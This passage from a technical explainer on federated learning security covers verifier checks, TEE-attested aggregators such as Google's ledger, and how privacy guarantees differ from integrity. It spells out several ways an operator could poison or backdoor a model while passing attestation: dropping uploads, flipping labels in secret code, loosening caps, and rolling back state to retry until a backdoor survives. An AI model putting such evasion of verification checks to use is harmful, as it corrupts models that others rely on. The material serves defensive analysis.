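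A dishonest aggregator escapes detection in any round where it omits some clients but includes the verifier. As with random rechecks of training steps, the chance of catching it grows with repetition. If it omits 10 percent of the clients in every round, and the verifier is a random client each time, the chance is 10 percent after one round and more than 99.99 percent after 100. The check therefore works well against an aggregator that cheats persistently to save money, but it offers little protection against model replacement, which needs only one round.

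The aggregator also mustn't know who the verifier is, or it could include that client's update and drop others. Secure aggregation helps hide the verifier's unusual update. But the schedule repeats after every client has had a turn as verifier, and the verifier announces its verdict to the group. If the aggregator can tell who made each announcement, it will know the whole schedule after the first cycle.

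More importantly, the test shows only that the verifier's update had an effect. An aggregator could include every honest update and add a backdoor, and the model would still label the verifier's pictures "bird". The method also conflicts with most other defences. A robust rule might remove the verifier's amplified update, and an attested client could send it only if the approved program included the amplification step. A group that lets clients amplify backdoors for testing will also find it harder to spot attackers who do the same.

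Nor can the verifier easily prove an accusation. If it reveals its pattern, the aggregator can reply that the client never planted it.

### Attested aggregators

An aggregator can also run its program in a TEE and attest it to the clients. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google does this for data from phones. A program called the ledger runs in a TEE and holds the decryption keys. Before a phone uploads anything, it checks the ledger's attestation report and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the upload and how often. The phone encrypts its upload so that only the ledger can unlock it, and binds the policy to the upload. When another program requests access, the ledger checks that program's attestation and releases the key only if the policy allows it. The phone therefore has to verify only one machine, even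 if hundreds process the data.

In the simplest version, each phone keeps a record of the reports and policies it accepted, and its owner can inspect it. An outsider trying to find every policy in use might have to examine every phone. A revision in March 2025 added a public log, run by an independent non-profit. Phones can now require the ledger's software and the access policy to appear in this log, so anyone can look up all the programs that might process a phone's data. The source code is also public, so anyone can rebuild a program and compare the hashes.

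*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google uses a later version in production to collect statistics about how people use its products. For example, a language model in a TEE sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and only totals with added noise leave the protected machines.

Meta's Papaya also uses TEEs for statistics and federated learning. Eichner and colleagues say that phones hide their contributions with random noise and send a TEE the encrypted seeds it needs to recreate that noise. They also say Papaya doesn't let outsiders verify the process.

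### Privacy is not integrity

These deployed systems attest the aggregator mainly to protect the people whose data it processes. Google's guarantee is differential privacy, which protects each upload whatever the other uploads contain. If 99 of 100 uploads are fake, the added noise still hides the real one, but the total consists almost entirely of what the attacker sent. Cheu and colleagues state that their key service does not stop anyone from injecting fake inputs.

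An operator who wants to distort the result also has some freedom that the privacy guarantee doesn't restrict:

- The software that passes encrypted uploads to the TEEs is not itself attested. The access policy limits how often a program may use an upload, but it doesn't require the program to use it at all, so the operator can leave uploads out.
- Eichner and colleagues allow companies to keep some of the processing secret, as long as the secret code handles each person's data separately before the noise is added. Privacy survives even if this code changes the data. In model training, the same code could reverse every label.
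- Differential privacy requires a cap on each upload's influence, which works much like a norm bound. In the production system, however, the access policy doesn't fix the size of the cap. A loose cap leaves privacy intact, because the program adds more noise to match, but it gives a poisoner more room.

The same hardware could do more against poisoning if the policy also fixed the robust rule, its settings and the list of inputs. A TEE can decrypt each update and run Krum or the median at close to normal speed, without letting the operator read the updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite SEAR, a 2021 system that relies on a TEE to combine private updates with robust aggregation. Such a system doesn't need a rule that is easy to prove, and clients don't have to post a commitment for every weight.

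The program in the TEE would also have to sign the new model together with the hashes of its inputs. Otherwise the operator could run the right program and then send the clients a different model. ExclaveFL's records link inputs to outputs this way. Even then, attestation proves only that the aggregator followed the aggregation rule, so any poisoned update that the rule accepts still enters the model.

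Attestation also makes clients rely on hardware that the aggregator's operator can usually access. The proofs of Lesaignoux and colleagues don't have this weakness, because a false result fails the check no matter who owns the aggregator's computer.

### Rollback and forked copies

An operator who controls an attested aggregator's saved state can cheat even if the aggregator runs the right program. In a rollback attack, the operator returns the program to an earlier state. In a forking attack, the operator starts several copies from the same state, and each runs as if it were the only one. Checking the attestation doesn't help, because every copy has the right measurement and can answer a new challenge.

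Eichner and colleagues focus mainly on privacy. An operator could run the same calculation many times and average out the noise, or run it with and without one person's data and compare the results.

Both attacks also help with poisoning. Suppose the aggregator uses bucketing, which groups updates at random. The operator is working with a malicious client and knows that about one grouping in 20 would let the client's update through. It saves the program's state, runs the round and checks the new model for the backdoor. If the backdoor is missing, it restores the saved state and tries again with a new random grouping. After 60 attempts, it has a 95 percent chance of having succeeded, and the clients see only one round with a valid attestation. With a fork, the operator could give each half of the hospitals a different model, both from the approved program.

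The ledger defends against rollback by keeping its record of past uses in the same memory as the decryption keys. An operator who restarts it to erase the record also destroys the keys, and nobody can then read the uploads. But an ordinary crash would destroy the keys too, so Google keeps copies on several TEEs, which use the Raft protocol to agree on every change. A change counts only when a majority has recorded it. Any two majorities have at least one machine in common, and that machine won't accept two conflicting changes. This works as long as the TEEs are sound, since a compromised machine could accept both.

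In the production system, a program can finish its calculation before it records anything, but the result stays encrypted until the program registers the change with the key service and gets the key. If the policy allows only one use of the data, two forked copies can both finish the calculation, but only one can release its result. The same rule in federated learning would allow one model per round and prevent the 60 attempts.

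Clients who rely on a public board or log face a similar problem, because an operator might show different versions to different clients. Each group would then see a complete list of inputs and a valid proof, but for a different model. The protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues assumes one board with one final list per round. In practice, clients would have to compare what they see, or use a log run by someone other than the aggregator, as Google's phones do.
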